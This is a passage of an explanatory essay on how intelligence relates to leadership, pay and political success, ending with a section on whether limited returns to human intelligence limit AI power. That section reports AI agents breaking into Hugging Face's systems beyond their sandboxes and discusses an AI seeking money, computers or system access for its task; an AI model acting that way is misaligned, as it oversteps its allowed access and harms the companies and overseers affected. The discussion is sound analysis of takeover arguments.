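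| Test | Candidates who lost, compared with the population | Elected councillors, compared with the population |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.09 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Verbal | +0.21 SD | +0.35 SD |
| Arithmetic | +0.16 SD | +0.33 SD |
| Leadership motivation | +0.34 SD | +0.44 SD |
| Dutifulness | +0.25 SD | +0.41 SD |

Candidates scored higher than the population, and the winners scored higher still. The results on the army's overall intelligence score were very similar to those in Sweden. A smaller sample of parliamentary candidates suggested that national politicians have slightly higher cognitive scores than local ones and considerably higher noncognitive scores.

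The winners' test scores did not necessarily make them popular. About half of voters in a 2017 survey said they knew their candidate personally, and many others may have judged candidates by their education or job, both of which are related to ability.

The personality results come from the conscripts' own answers, so future politicians might simply have been better at giving a good impression. The army's test includes a scale designed to detect this, and politicians scored only slightly higher on it than other men.

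Jokela and colleagues also examined whether politicians' traits affect how well they govern. They looked at close contests for seats between candidates of the same party. Municipalities that elected more people with high leadership motivation had healthier finances. The estimates for cognitive ability were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

### American elites

The best-known estimates for the United States suggest that its elites are much more intelligent than Sweden's. Wai (2013), in *Investigating America's elite*, had no individual test scores, so he used the colleges people had attended instead. He counted people as likely to be in the top 1 percent in ability if they had attended one of 29 American colleges, a leading law or business school, or one of a few comparable foreign universities. The 29 colleges each had a median SAT score of at least 1400, which would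 put their typical student in the top 1 percent of all 17-year-olds.

| Group | Number of people | Attended an elite school | Attended Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 424 | 45.0% | 11.3% |
| Senators | 100 | 41.0% | 12.0% |
| Federal judges | 789 | 40.9% | 11.9% |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 500 | 38.6% | 13.2% |
| Members of the House | 441 | 20.6% | 6.6% |

The share of chief executives who had attended an elite school changed little from 1996 to 2014. A later paper by Wai and Rindermann, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015), found that it was between 37.5 and 41 percent at four points in that period. Among billionaires, the share varied more by industry. About 69 percent of those who made their money in investments had attended an elite school, compared with 23 percent in food and beverages.

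Wai put 39 percent of American chief executives in the top 1 percent for cognitive ability. That is hard to reconcile with Swedish test scores, in which Adams and colleagues found only 17 percent of large-company chiefs in the top 4 percent. If Wai's figure were correct, the average IQ of American chiefs would probably be about 130.

Part of the difference could be real, because Fortune 500 companies are larger and their chiefs are a more select group. If these 500 chiefs were the most successful of about 150 million American workers, a correlation of 0.31 between ability and success would give them an average IQ of about 122. Roughly 18 percent would then be in the top 1 percent for ability, which is still less than half of Wai's estimate.

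The rest of the difference probably comes from using colleges to estimate ability. *Reflections on Wai and Colleagues' Historical Analysis of Time 100*, a 2019 response to Wai's later work, notes that elite colleges also select students for special talents, leadership and charm, and may accept some with much lower test scores than others. Future executives and senators could be especially likely to get in for such reasons. Wai accepts that colleges admit some athletes and children of former students with lower scores, but expects very able people who choose less selective colleges to roughly balance these errors. Nobody can check this without individual scores.

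Another problem is that the college test scores are from around 2013, while the average ages of the five groups ranged from about 56 to 66. Wai argues that the same universities have topped the rankings for a century, but that doesn't show that their students' scores were always as high as they are now.

In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Wai said that people in the top 1 percent for ability were 45 times as common among American billionaires as expected by chance, and 85 times as common among powerful men. Both figures use elite-school attendance as a proxy for ability. Because 1 percent of the population is in the top 1 percent, "45 times" means that 45 percent of billionaires had attended an elite school.

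Wai, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Successful and Influential Americans Come from a Surprisingly Narrow Range*, found that extraordinary achievers were more likely than others in their fields to have attended one of 34 institutions, out of roughly 4,000 in the country. Harvard stood out most, and the public tended to underestimate the strength of the link. Ability could account for some of the link, but a famous university also offers contacts and a reputation that can help graduates of any ability.

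## Whether leaders can be too intelligent for their followers

High intelligence might stop helping leaders, or even become a disadvantage, if it makes them hard for their followers to understand. This could be one reason why the most intelligent people rarely hold the most powerful positions.

On average, intelligence helps leaders somewhat. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found that intelligence predicts both who becomes a leader and how effective leaders are. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, gives their overall correlation as 0.27 after correction for range restriction. Intelligence correlated 0.33 with the output of the leader's group, but only 0.17 with other people's ratings of the leader's effectiveness. A leader at the 84th percentile of intelligence would on average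 be at about the 63rd percentile for group output and the 57th for ratings.

Part of the gap could arise because ratings depend on what people notice and like. A good plan can improve a group's results even if its members find the person who made it confusing or distant. But the two correlations come from different studies, so other differences between the studies could also contribute.

A correlation measures how closely the relationship between two things follows a straight line. If intelligence helps leaders up to some point and hurts them beyond it, the two effects partly cancel out, and the correlation looks small even though intelligence matters a lot.

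### Simonton's model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a curve of this kind in 1985. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of published papers, he describes four versions of the model, each more realistic than the last.

In the first version, a person's influence depends only on how many group members are less intelligent. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16, someone with an IQ of 100 is ahead of 50 percent of the population, someone with 116 is ahead of 84 percent, and someone with 132 is ahead of 98 percent. More intelligence always increases influence, but above an IQ of about 120 it adds very little.

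The second version accounts for whether people can follow what the leader says. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing*, explain that very intelligent leaders may propose solutions that others find hard to understand, use complicated language and seem too cerebral to belong to the group. Simonton assumed that a leader can persuade people who are up to one standard deviation less intelligent. The best level of intelligence for a leader is then only half a standard deviation above the group's average, because most people are near the middle of a bell curve.

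The third version adds critics. Anyone more intelligent than the leader might spot mistakes and offer better ideas, so Simonton subtracted the share of potential critics from the share of people the leader can persuade. If the leader is x standard deviations above the average, and Φ(x) is the share of the group below that point, then

net support = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

To find the peak, suppose that the leader becomes slightly more intelligent. People who were just above the leader turn from critics into followers, which counts twice. People who were only just able to follow the leader no longer can. Net support therefore peaks at the point where there are twice as many people one standard deviation below the leader as at the leader's own level. On a bell curve, the ratio between these two numbers is e^(x − 0.5), which equals 2 when

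x = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

In a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the ideal leader would have an IQ of about 118:

| Leader's IQ | People the leader can persuade | Potential critics | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9% |
| 107.5 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4% |
| 118 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| 130 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| 145 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

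The fourth version applies the same reasoning to groups with different averages. If a group's average IQ is 120, its ideal leader would have an IQ of about 138. The gap between leader and group is smaller if members mainly want support and good relationships, and larger if they mainly want to get a task done. Simonton puts it at 8 to 20 points.

### How much the limit on understanding matters

The peak exists only because Simonton assumed that people stop following a leader who is too far above them. Nothing in the model explains why the limit should be exactly one standard deviation. If it is c standard deviations instead, the same derivation puts the peak at

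x = c/2 + (ln 2)/c

| Largest gap across which people can follow the leader | Ideal IQ | Net support for the ideal leader | Net support for a leader with an IQ of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 118 | 19% | 2% |
| 2 standard deviations | 120 | 57% | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations | 126 | 81% | 50% |
| 4 standard deviations | 133 | 94% | 84% |

The ideal IQ rises slowly at first as the limit widens, and is about 1.7 standard deviations above average when the limit is three standard deviations. The last column changes much more. A leader with an IQ of 145 who can explain things to people three standard deviations below has 50 percent net support, far more than anyone can get with a limit of one. In this model, being able to explain ideas clearly matters more than having the ideal IQ.

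If a leader can simplify ideas for everyone without losing anything, net support becomes 2Φ(x) − 1, which keeps rising with intelligence instead of peaking. Antonakis and colleagues doubt that leaders can do this, because a simplified message may sound condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. That is plausible for some leaders, but good teachers often explain difficult ideas without either problem. More intelligent people may also be better at explaining things, since intelligence tests partly measure verbal ability.

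The model also leaves out the quality of a leader's decisions. A leader who persuades fewer people but makes much better decisions could still achieve more, particularly if followers can see the results.

### A test with middle managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory with managers whose average age was 38. Most worked for seven multinational companies, in industries such as insurance, food manufacturing and banking, and the rest were taking an executive education course. The managers took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test, and filled in a long personality questionnaire. About eight colleagues rated each manager anonymously online, mostly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss. The companies' human resources offices provided the raters' names, so managers could not pick people who liked them.

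The study covered 379 managers, but only 171 took the intelligence test, because there was not always time for it. Those 171 had an average IQ of about 111.

The raters described how often a manager showed behavior typical of good leaders, such as inspiring people, paying attention to individuals, setting a strategy and removing obstacles. They did the same for behavior typical of bad leaders, such as avoiding decisions or stepping in only after something has gone wrong.

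Antonakis and colleagues predicted that ratings for good leadership would peak at an IQ of about 124, 18 points above their estimate of the subordinates' average. After they adjusted for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, the ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of good leadership, though for one of the eight only by a lenient standard. Satisfaction with the manager and ratings of the manager's overall effectiveness also peaked at about 119.

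Adding intelligence as a straight-line effect explained only about 0.5 percentage points more of the variation in ratings than the other traits alone. Allowing for a curve explained another 3.4 points.

Among managers with an IQ of about 106, one standard deviation more intelligence (about 12 points in this group) went with ratings 0.55 standard deviations higher. At an IQ of about 128, the same difference went with ratings 0.61 standard deviations lower. The decline was clearly statistically significant at 128 but less certain at 124.

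The decline is probably less steep than these figures suggest. The study fitted a parabola, whose slope changes at a constant rate, so the reported slopes imply a peak at an IQ of about 117 rather than 120. If the peak is at 120 and the slope for the average manager is right, the slope at 128 would be only about −0.3.

Very intelligent managers did not get higher ratings for harmful behavior, although Antonakis and colleagues had expected that they would. In *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2017) concludes that these managers were struggling to use good methods rather than using bad ones. Coworkers who simply disliked very intelligent managers would probably have given them worse ratings for both good and harmful behavior.

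### How strong this evidence is

The study's main weakness is that it included few highly intelligent managers. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 scored above the level where ratings peaked, and only about 10 scored above the level where the decline became clear. A parabola fitted to all the managers also has to fall after its peak as steeply as it rose, so it could show a decline at the top even if ratings actually rose with intelligence and then levelled off. The study is therefore better evidence that the benefit of intelligence shrinks at higher levels than that high intelligence is harmful.

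A parabola is symmetrical, so even if the curve is right, a manager with an IQ of 130 would get about the same ratings as one with an IQ of 110, which is close to the average for this group. The curve therefore does not mean that very intelligent managers are bad leaders.

When Antonakis and colleagues left out the one manager with an unusually high score, the curve became slightly stronger. The results were similar when they included all 379 managers and used a statistical method to handle missing scores. Because a model with almost 40 predictors can easily fit chance patterns in a sample of 171, they also predicted each manager's ratings from the data on the others. The average error was 0.33 rating points with intelligence in the model and 0.37 without it. These checks make it less likely that the result is due to chance, but they can't make up for the lack of very high scorers.

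The managers may also have been an unusual group. If companies quickly promote very intelligent people who are also good with others, the very intelligent people still in middle management would have weaker social skills than average. Their ratings would then be lower even if intelligence itself did no harm. Adjusting for personality removes only part of this problem, because the managers described their own personalities.

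The study also did not test the most distinctive part of Simonton's theory, that a leader's ideal IQ depends on the group. Antonakis and colleagues did not measure the subordinates' intelligence but assumed an average of 106, based on typical scores for office workers. The University of Lausanne nevertheless announced that the ideal IQ "depended directly on the average intelligence of their team". To check this, researchers would have to test both leaders and followers and see whether the ideal IQ is higher in more intelligent groups.

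The predicted peak was not very precise either. Office workers' average IQ could plausibly be from 104 to 108, and the ideal gap between leaders and followers is from 8 to 20 points, so any peak between 112 and 128 would have fit some version of the theory.

The study measured colleagues' opinions of managers rather than the managers' results. Raters often disagreed, and differences between managers accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in individual ratings, though averaging several raters' scores was more reliable. Antonakis and colleagues stress that a manager can be effective without seeming so, and they expect intelligence to matter more for objective results and at higher levels of management.

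For the same reason, they reject Malcolm Gladwell's popular claim in *Outliers* that intelligence brings no measurable advantage above an IQ of about 120. They find a peak at about 120 in how colleagues see a manager, whereas Gladwell was writing about success in general.

### What this could mean for careers

Colleagues' opinions can still affect who gets promoted. The University of Lausanne raises the possibility that ratings from subordinates and peers may hold back very intelligent people who would do well in senior jobs. If so, companies would pass over some of their ablest candidates for the jobs where their ability would be most useful.

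Antonakis and colleagues expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, or absent, because people judge them more by results. They cite the college-based estimate for American chief executives, but the Swedish test scores are better evidence. In the Swedish data, pay kept rising with ability up to the highest scores.

Simonton's model could also help explain why Swedish chief executives and members of parliament do not have higher average scores, but a modest correlation between ability and success is enough to explain this.

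### Monarchs and presidents

Researchers can compare popularity with performance in historical leaders, although they have to estimate the leaders' intelligence from biographies. In a study of 342 European monarchs, Simonton found a correlation of 0.67 between rated intelligence and rated leadership. Monarchs usually inherit their position, so they don't need to win support to get it. However, Simonton (2018) points out in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* that the raters knew which monarch they were judging, so a monarch's reputation for success could have raised their intelligence rating.

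Simonton tried to avoid this problem when studying US presidents. Researchers took descriptions of each president's personality from biographies and removed anything that would identify him. Other people then chose which of 300 adjectives fitted each description. Presidents with wide interests also tended to be artistic, inventive, curious and intelligent, and Simonton combined these and a few other traits into a measure called intellectual brilliance. This measure is broader than intelligence, and is more closely related to having wide interests and being artistic than to being intelligent.

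Brilliance correlated at 0.56 with how historians and other experts rated the presidents' performance. It was the only one of 14 personality measures related to these ratings. Most of the differences between presidents had other causes. Five factors explained 77 percent of the variation in one set of ratings: how long presidents served, whether they led the country in a war, and whether they were assassinated, involved in a scandal or war heroes. Adding brilliance raised the figure to 82 percent.

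Estimates of the presidents' IQs are very rough, and they correlated with performance at only 0.31 to 0.35. The psychologist Catharine Cox had estimated IQs for eight presidents from their achievements in childhood and youth. Simonton calculated IQs for the other 34 from their brilliance and openness to experience, so those 34 figures are not an independent measure of intelligence.

Ratings of presidents' performance rose steadily with brilliance, without peaking. This fits the idea that very high intelligence hurts leaders' popularity more than their results. But a curved relationship would be hard to detect among about 40 presidents, and Antonakis and colleagues considered a similar data set too small to test for one.

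The experts' ratings are also opinions, though better informed than those of followers. In an experiment, Simonton gave college students a few facts about anonymous presidents, including how intelligent they were. The students' ratings closely matched those of historians. People may share an idea of a great leader, and intelligence may be part of it. Some of the link between brilliance and rated performance could therefore come from this idea rather than from better government.

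Voters seem to have been less impressed by high intelligence. Simonton found that highly intelligent presidents were much less likely to win by a landslide. The psychologist Cecil Gibb had similarly written in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". But the size of a victory also depends on the economy, the opponent and whether the president is already in office, and there have been too few elections to separate these effects reliably. In Sweden and Finland, winning candidates had higher test scores than losing ones, so voters there don't seem to avoid intelligent candidates, at least within the range where most politicians score.

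## Whether emotional intelligence and political skill predict success beyond general ability

Skill with people might matter more than reasoning if very intelligent managers lose support because colleagues find them hard to follow. The psychologist and journalist Daniel Goleman popularized this idea in his 1995 book *Emotional Intelligence*, subtitled "Why It Can Matter More Than IQ". Joseph and Newman write in *Emotional Intelligence: Some Research Findings and Remaining Questions* (2015) that such claims helped make emotional intelligence a popular tool for hiring and training. Other supporters made stronger claims. In *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational and Transactional Leadership* (2010), Harms and Credé quote a claim from 1999 that emotional skills account for close to 90 percent of the difference between outstanding and average leaders.

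### Tests and questionnaires

Psychologists use "emotional intelligence" to mean two different things. One is a form of intelligence, measured by ability tests with scored answers. In the best known of these tests, the MSCEIT, people identify the emotions in pictures or choose how to handle an emotion in an imagined situation. Their scores depend on how well their answers match those of experts or of most other people.

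Mixed measures combine emotional skills with personality traits and confidence, and usually ask people to describe themselves. One such questionnaire, the Bar-On inventory, includes the statements "I like my friends" and "I fight with people". These examples come from *Does Leadership Still Not Need Emotional Intelligence?* by Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues, an exchange of letters between three defenders of emotional intelligence and three critics. The critics, Harms, Credé and Wood, object that getting along with friends may result from emotional intelligence but is not the same as having it. They also quote Cary Cherniss, an advocate of emotional intelligence, who warned that the models differ so much that the concept is "in danger of becoming meaningless".

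Ability tests have problems too. The MSCEIT doesn't measure whether people can express emotions or control their own, and some of its questions involve matching emotions to colors and tastes. Knowing the best way to respond to an angry customer is different from staying calm in front of one. But Joseph and Newman cite evidence that the test measures a specific ability that sits below general intelligence in the usual hierarchy of mental abilities. This supports calling it intelligence, but it means that part of what the test predicts could be due to general ability.

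### What a new measure has to add

A new test can predict job performance simply because it overlaps with older ones. To find out whether it has incremental validity, researchers predict performance from general ability and the Big Five personality traits, then add the new test and see how much more of the variation they can explain. With general ability as the only earlier predictor, the gain is

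gain = (r₂ − r₁c)² / (1 − c²)

where r₁ is the correlation between general ability and performance, r₂ is the correlation between the new test and performance, and c is the correlation between the two tests. If c is zero, the new test adds its full squared correlation. If the new test predicts performance only through its overlap with general ability, r₂ equals r₁c and the gain is zero.

Joseph and Newman estimated these gains for both kinds of measure in an earlier paper, *Emotional Intelligence: An Integrative Meta-Analysis and Cascading Model* (2010), as did O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues in *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2011). The table's last column shows the expected performance of people who are average in general ability and personality but one standard deviation above average in whatever else the emotional measure captures.

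| Measure | Meta-analysis | Additional variation explained | Expected performance percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test, all jobs | Joseph and Newman | 0.2 points | 52nd |
| Ability test, all jobs | O'Boyle and colleagues | 0.4 points | 53rd |
| Ability test, emotionally demanding jobs | Joseph and Newman | 1.5 points | 55th |
| Mixed measure, all jobs | O'Boyle and colleagues | 6.8 points | 60th |
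| Mixed measure, all jobs | Joseph and Newman | 14.2 points | 65th |

Ability tests of emotional intelligence add almost nothing to the prediction of job performance on average, but results differ between jobs. Some jobs require people to manage their feelings and how they show them, as when a flight attendant stays friendly with a rude passenger. People with higher scores performed better in these jobs and worse in jobs with few emotional demands. The ability to regulate emotions accounted for most of the benefit.

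The gains for ability tests may also be underestimated, because they depend on how strongly general ability predicts performance. O'Boyle and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.56, well above the 0.31 that Sackett and colleagues later estimated. If an emotional ability test correlates at 0.24 with performance and 0.3 with general ability, it would add 0.6 points under the older estimate and a still modest 2.4 points under the newer one, before any adjustment for personality.

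Dasborough and colleagues point out that emotional intelligence predicts job performance about as well as general ability does in uncorrected correlations. In O'Boyle and colleagues' data, the average uncorrected correlation was 0.24 for all measures of emotional intelligence and 0.21 for ability tests of emotional intelligence. For general ability, the uncorrected averages in the meta-analyses discussed earlier are between 0.16 and 0.24. This supports the claim that emotional intelligence is a useful predictor, but not Goleman's stronger claim that it predicts performance better than IQ.

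### Why mixed measures looked so successful

Mixed measures of emotional intelligence seemed to be among the best predictors of job performance, with an estimated correlation of 0.47 in Joseph and Newman's meta-analysis. Joseph, Jin and colleagues re-examined this result in *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015) and found that the questionnaires overlapped heavily with seven other measures: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, general mental ability, emotional ability, confidence in one's own abilities, and self-rated job performance.

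Mixed emotional intelligence no longer predicted performance after adjustment for all seven factors. The earlier analyses had adjusted for general ability and the Big Five but not for confidence or self-rated performance. The questionnaires therefore seem to predict performance by combining several useful predictors rather than by measuring a separate emotional skill. An employer might still find the combination useful.

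If emotional skill makes people better at their jobs and they rate their work higher as a result, adjusting for self-rated performance could remove part of the skill's real benefit. But this explanation is less convincing for questionnaires that contain so many questions about confidence and personality.

Ability tests did better in this analysis than in the earlier ones. Among people who were alike in the other respects, those who scored one standard deviation higher in emotional ability performed 0.19 standard deviations better on average. Harms, Credé and Wood think the meta-analyses disagree mainly because O'Boyle and colleagues included many student samples that didn't measure job performance.

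Defenders also rely on relative importance analysis, which Lang and Kell used to divide credit between general and specific abilities. By this method, mixed and self-report measures were the second-best predictors of job performance, ahead of each of the Big Five traits. However, a measure can get a large share of the credit without improving the prediction. Harms, Credé and Wood give the example of four traits that each correlate with performance at 0.2 and with each other at 0.3. Together they explain 8.4 percent of the variation in performance. A fifth measure that adds up the other four can't improve the prediction, yet it gets 22.5 percent of the credit, more than any single trait. A mixed questionnaire could look important for the same reason.

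Pooling different questionnaires can also hide their overlap with personality. In the critics' example, one questionnaire mostly measures emotional stability and another mostly measures agreeableness. Personality explains half of the variation in each, but a meta-analysis that averages their correlations would put the figure at only 32 percent. Emotional intelligence would then seem more distinct from personality than either questionnaire is.

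### Leaders and the people who rate them

Some researchers expect emotional intelligence to matter most for leaders, who need to inspire and support other people. Harms and Credé combined 62 samples with 7,145 leaders. They looked mainly at "transformational" leadership, which includes setting an inspiring goal, encouraging new ideas and paying attention to each person's needs. The results depended heavily on who did the rating:

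| Measure of emotional intelligence | Same person rated the leadership | Someone else rated the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Self-description and similar ratings | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Ability tests | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Leaders at the 84th percentile of emotional intelligence would, on average, be at about the 71st percentile of leadership if the correlation were 0.56, but only the 55th if it were 0.12. People who think well of themselves tend to rate themselves highly on both emotional skill and leadership, which produces a correlation between the ratings even if the two are unrelated.

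The lower figures may also be wrong. Leaders' ratings of their own emotional intelligence correlated with other people's ratings of it at only 0.16, though this comes from just 175 people. When two sets of ratings agree so little, at least one must contain large errors, and errors lower the correlation with leadership. Ability tests avoid this problem, but only four studies compared them with other people's ratings of leadership. Those studies covered 441 leaders in total, too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.14, even though the observed one was 0.04 (0.05 after correction). A correlation of 0.14 would be close to the 0.17 that Judge and colleagues found between intelligence and ratings of leaders' effectiveness.

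Larger studies are needed to settle the question. Harms, Credé and Wood calculate that a researcher would need about 460 people to detect a correlation of 0.13 reliably, and more than 3,100 to detect one of 0.05. They add that small studies tend to be published when chance has inflated their results, so published correlations are often too high.

### Newer reviews

Later reviews cover many more studies and show similar differences between measures. *Emotional Intelligence and Job Performance* (Grobelny, Paniotova-Maczka and Radke, 2021) included more than twice as many studies of job performance as earlier meta-analyses. In a summary of the results, Grobelny reports that self-report measures were most strongly related to performance and tests with scored answers least strongly.

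A meta-analysis of data on more than 65,000 business owners comes closest to supporting Goleman. Emotional intelligence predicted the owners' business success better than general mental ability did, as Ellwood (2021) reports in *Emotional intelligence is more important for being a successful entrepreneur*. This is plausible because entrepreneurs depend on customers, investors and employees. But if most of the owners described their own emotional skills, the result could also reflect confidence, which success might have increased.

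In the largest review so far, Tyler Robinson and Ethan Zell combined 62 meta-analyses covering more than a million participants. Emotional intelligence correlated on average at 0.28 with a wide range of good outcomes, including mental health, school performance and success at work. Petrova (2026), in *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing*, reports that it was related to these outcomes at least as strongly as any Big Five trait. The correlations were highest when people reported both their emotional intelligence and their outcomes themselves, and considerably lower when researchers measured one of the two objectively.

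Robinson and Zell think this problem may partly explain why the link looked especially strong for success at work. They recommend dropping mixed measures and studying emotional abilities and self-described traits separately. Their comparison with the Big Five also doesn't show whether emotional intelligence adds to a prediction based on general ability.

### Whether emotional skill can make up for lower ability

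The average gain from emotional intelligence could be small because it helps some people much more than others. Cote and Miners (2006), in *Emotional intelligence, cognitive intelligence, and job performance*, proposed that it matters most for people with lower cognitive ability. An employee who is slow to solve technical problems might still do well by working smoothly with colleagues and asking the right person for help. Someone who solves such problems easily needs these skills less.

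Cote and Miners tested employees' emotional intelligence and cognitive ability and asked supervisors to rate their work. As they had predicted, emotional intelligence was more strongly related to task performance among employees with lower cognitive ability. The same was true of voluntary behavior that helped the organization, but not of voluntary help for individual colleagues.

Suppose that one standard deviation of emotional intelligence raises performance by 0.3 standard deviations among people one standard deviation below the mean in cognitive ability, and by 0.1 among those one above. The average effect is then about 0.2, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Most people at the top of business and politics score above average on cognitive tests, so emotional intelligence would matter less for them than for other workers.

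However, social skill can also make general ability more useful. In 2001, Gerald Ferris and colleagues found that general mental ability was more closely related to job performance among people with better social skills. An engineer with a good design, for example, may need to persuade others before the company will build it. The pattern might depend on whether a job mainly involves solving problems alone or working through other people.

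### Political skill

Political skill is the ability to understand people at work and use that understanding to influence them. Ferris and colleagues also developed its usual measure, the Political Skill Inventory, which has 18 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Examples are "I understand people very well" and "At work, I know a lot of important people and am well connected" (Blickle, Schneider and colleagues, 2011, *A Predictive Investigation of Reputation as Mediator of the Political-Skill/Career-Success Relationship*). Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018) note that, despite the name, research on political skill had taken place entirely within organizations, not among politicians.

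Scores on the political skill inventory were unrelated to general mental ability in the studies that introduced it, so anything political skill predicts should mostly be additional to what ability predicts. *Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, found that political skill predicted task performance even after adjusting for general mental ability and the Big Five.

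Three of the inventory's four parts predicted performance: networking ability, interpersonal influence and appearing sincere. The fourth, social astuteness, did not, although it is the part most concerned with understanding other people. Perhaps understanding others is not enough without the ability to influence them, or people are poor judges of how well they understand others.

Fewer studies have looked at pay and promotion. Blickle and colleagues asked German employees about their political skill, then asked about their income and rank a year later. Of the 338 people they contacted, 135 gave complete answers, and their average age was 35. Adding political skill to age and gender explained another 13 percentage points of the variation in rank and another 6 points of the variation in income. One standard deviation more political skill was associated with about €6,600 more income per year.

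Reputation seemed to explain much of the link between political skill and income. When Blickle and colleagues adjusted for whether employees thought their company valued them, the association fell by about 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. *Career success implications of political skill* (2009) examined five outcomes, including total pay and promotions, among 191 employees in a wide range of occupations. Political skill was related to four of the five, and networking ability mattered most.

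The benefit also depends on the workplace. Frieder, Ellen and Kapoutsis (2024), in *The Contingent Nature of the Political Skill-Employee Performance Relationship*, question the common view that political skill always improves performance. In *Getting ahead in murky waters* (2025), researchers surveyed employees and their bosses three times. Politically skilled employees had better relationships with their bosses, who in turn considered them more suitable for promotion. This effect was stronger in more political workplaces, so political skill may help people get promoted even where it doesn't make them better at their jobs.

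### Skill, confidence or past success

A high score on a self-report measure can mean that someone is skilled, that they are confident, or that they have already done well. A senior manager can truthfully claim to know many important people at work, because meeting them is part of the job. Political skill could therefore correlate with rank partly because promotion raises people's scores.

The one-year gap in the German study doesn't solve this problem. Blickle and colleagues didn't ask about income and rank in the first year, and most people's positions change little in a year. They also didn't test general ability, and the employees reported everything themselves, including their reputations.

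Sex differences provide another reason to doubt that self-reports measure emotional skill. Joseph and Newman report that women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on ability tests of emotional intelligence, but that men and women rate themselves almost equally. Either the ability tests favor women for reasons other than skill, or many people misjudge their own skill.

Ratings by colleagues are an obvious alternative to self-ratings, but Blickle, Ferris, Munyon and colleagues (2011), in *A multi source multi study investigation of job performance*, pointed out that studies predicting job performance had relied exclusively on people's own ratings of their political skill. Colleagues can also be biased, since they may assume that a successful person must be good with people. In a newer kind of test, people say how they would respond to various situations at work. Their scores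 depend less on the wish to make a good impression, and they improve predictions of popularity at work.

A stronger test would have others rate people's social skill before they start their careers, then compare those ratings with later pay among people of equal general ability. The Swedish draft interviews come closest, but they gave each man a single score that also covered traits such as perseverance, so they can't show how much of the link with pay came from social skill.

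## The argument that weak human returns limit the power of AI

The most intelligent people rarely run companies or countries. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, would not automatically take power either.

People who make this argument often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that intelligence doesn't make anyone want to dominate. The second is that, beyond some point, more intelligence hardly improves long-range plans. The third is that power comes from the authority and trust that other people grant. Each claim could be true without the others, since a machine might lack only the motive, only the ability or only the followers it would need to rule.

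### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence helps an animal or a machine reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct. Humans descend from primates who used intelligence to compete for status, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. AI did not evolve this way, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

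Part of the evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun infer that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The female elephants show that intelligent animals can live without a clear hierarchy, but comparing them with males doesn't isolate the effect of testosterone, because the sexes differ in other ways too.

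Zador and LeCun write that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us", but cite no study. LeCun later went further, writing in a social media post that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", as reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He expects AI to surpass humans in every domain and still serve them, much as a brilliant employee works for a less brilliant boss.

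The weaker statement is true but proves little, because even if intelligence had no effect on who seeks power, only 1 percent of power seekers would be in the top 1 percent for ability. The stronger statement is probably wrong. In Finland, even the municipal candidates who lost scored almost 0.2 standard deviations above the population average on the army's verbal and arithmetic tests. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 1.6 percent of them are in the top 1 percent. Very able people are therefore somewhat more likely than others to run for office, though many candidates for a local council surely don't want to dominate anyone.

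A bigger problem is that people can seek power without any drive to dominate. A chief executive might buy a rival company just to meet a sales target. An AI could likewise try to get money, computers or access to other systems because they help with its task. LeCun can rule this out only if developers can reliably choose an AI's goals, and studies of human intelligence and careers can't show whether they can.

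LeCun did not change his mind after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blames poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents. He says the agents did exactly what people had asked. If so, AI agents can break into another company's systems without any urge to dominate, and the lack of that urge offers little protection against this kind of harm. In their article, Zador and LeCun do warn of weapons, economic disruption and failures in critical systems.

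LeCun now also makes an argument about AI's abilities. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The first point could stop being true as AI improves, whereas the claim about motive is supposed to hold however capable AI becomes.

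### Whether better long-range plans are possible

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the fullest argument about ability in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI may one day far outperform people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI that carries out plans over years, but they doubt that such an AI would have a decisive advantage over humanity.

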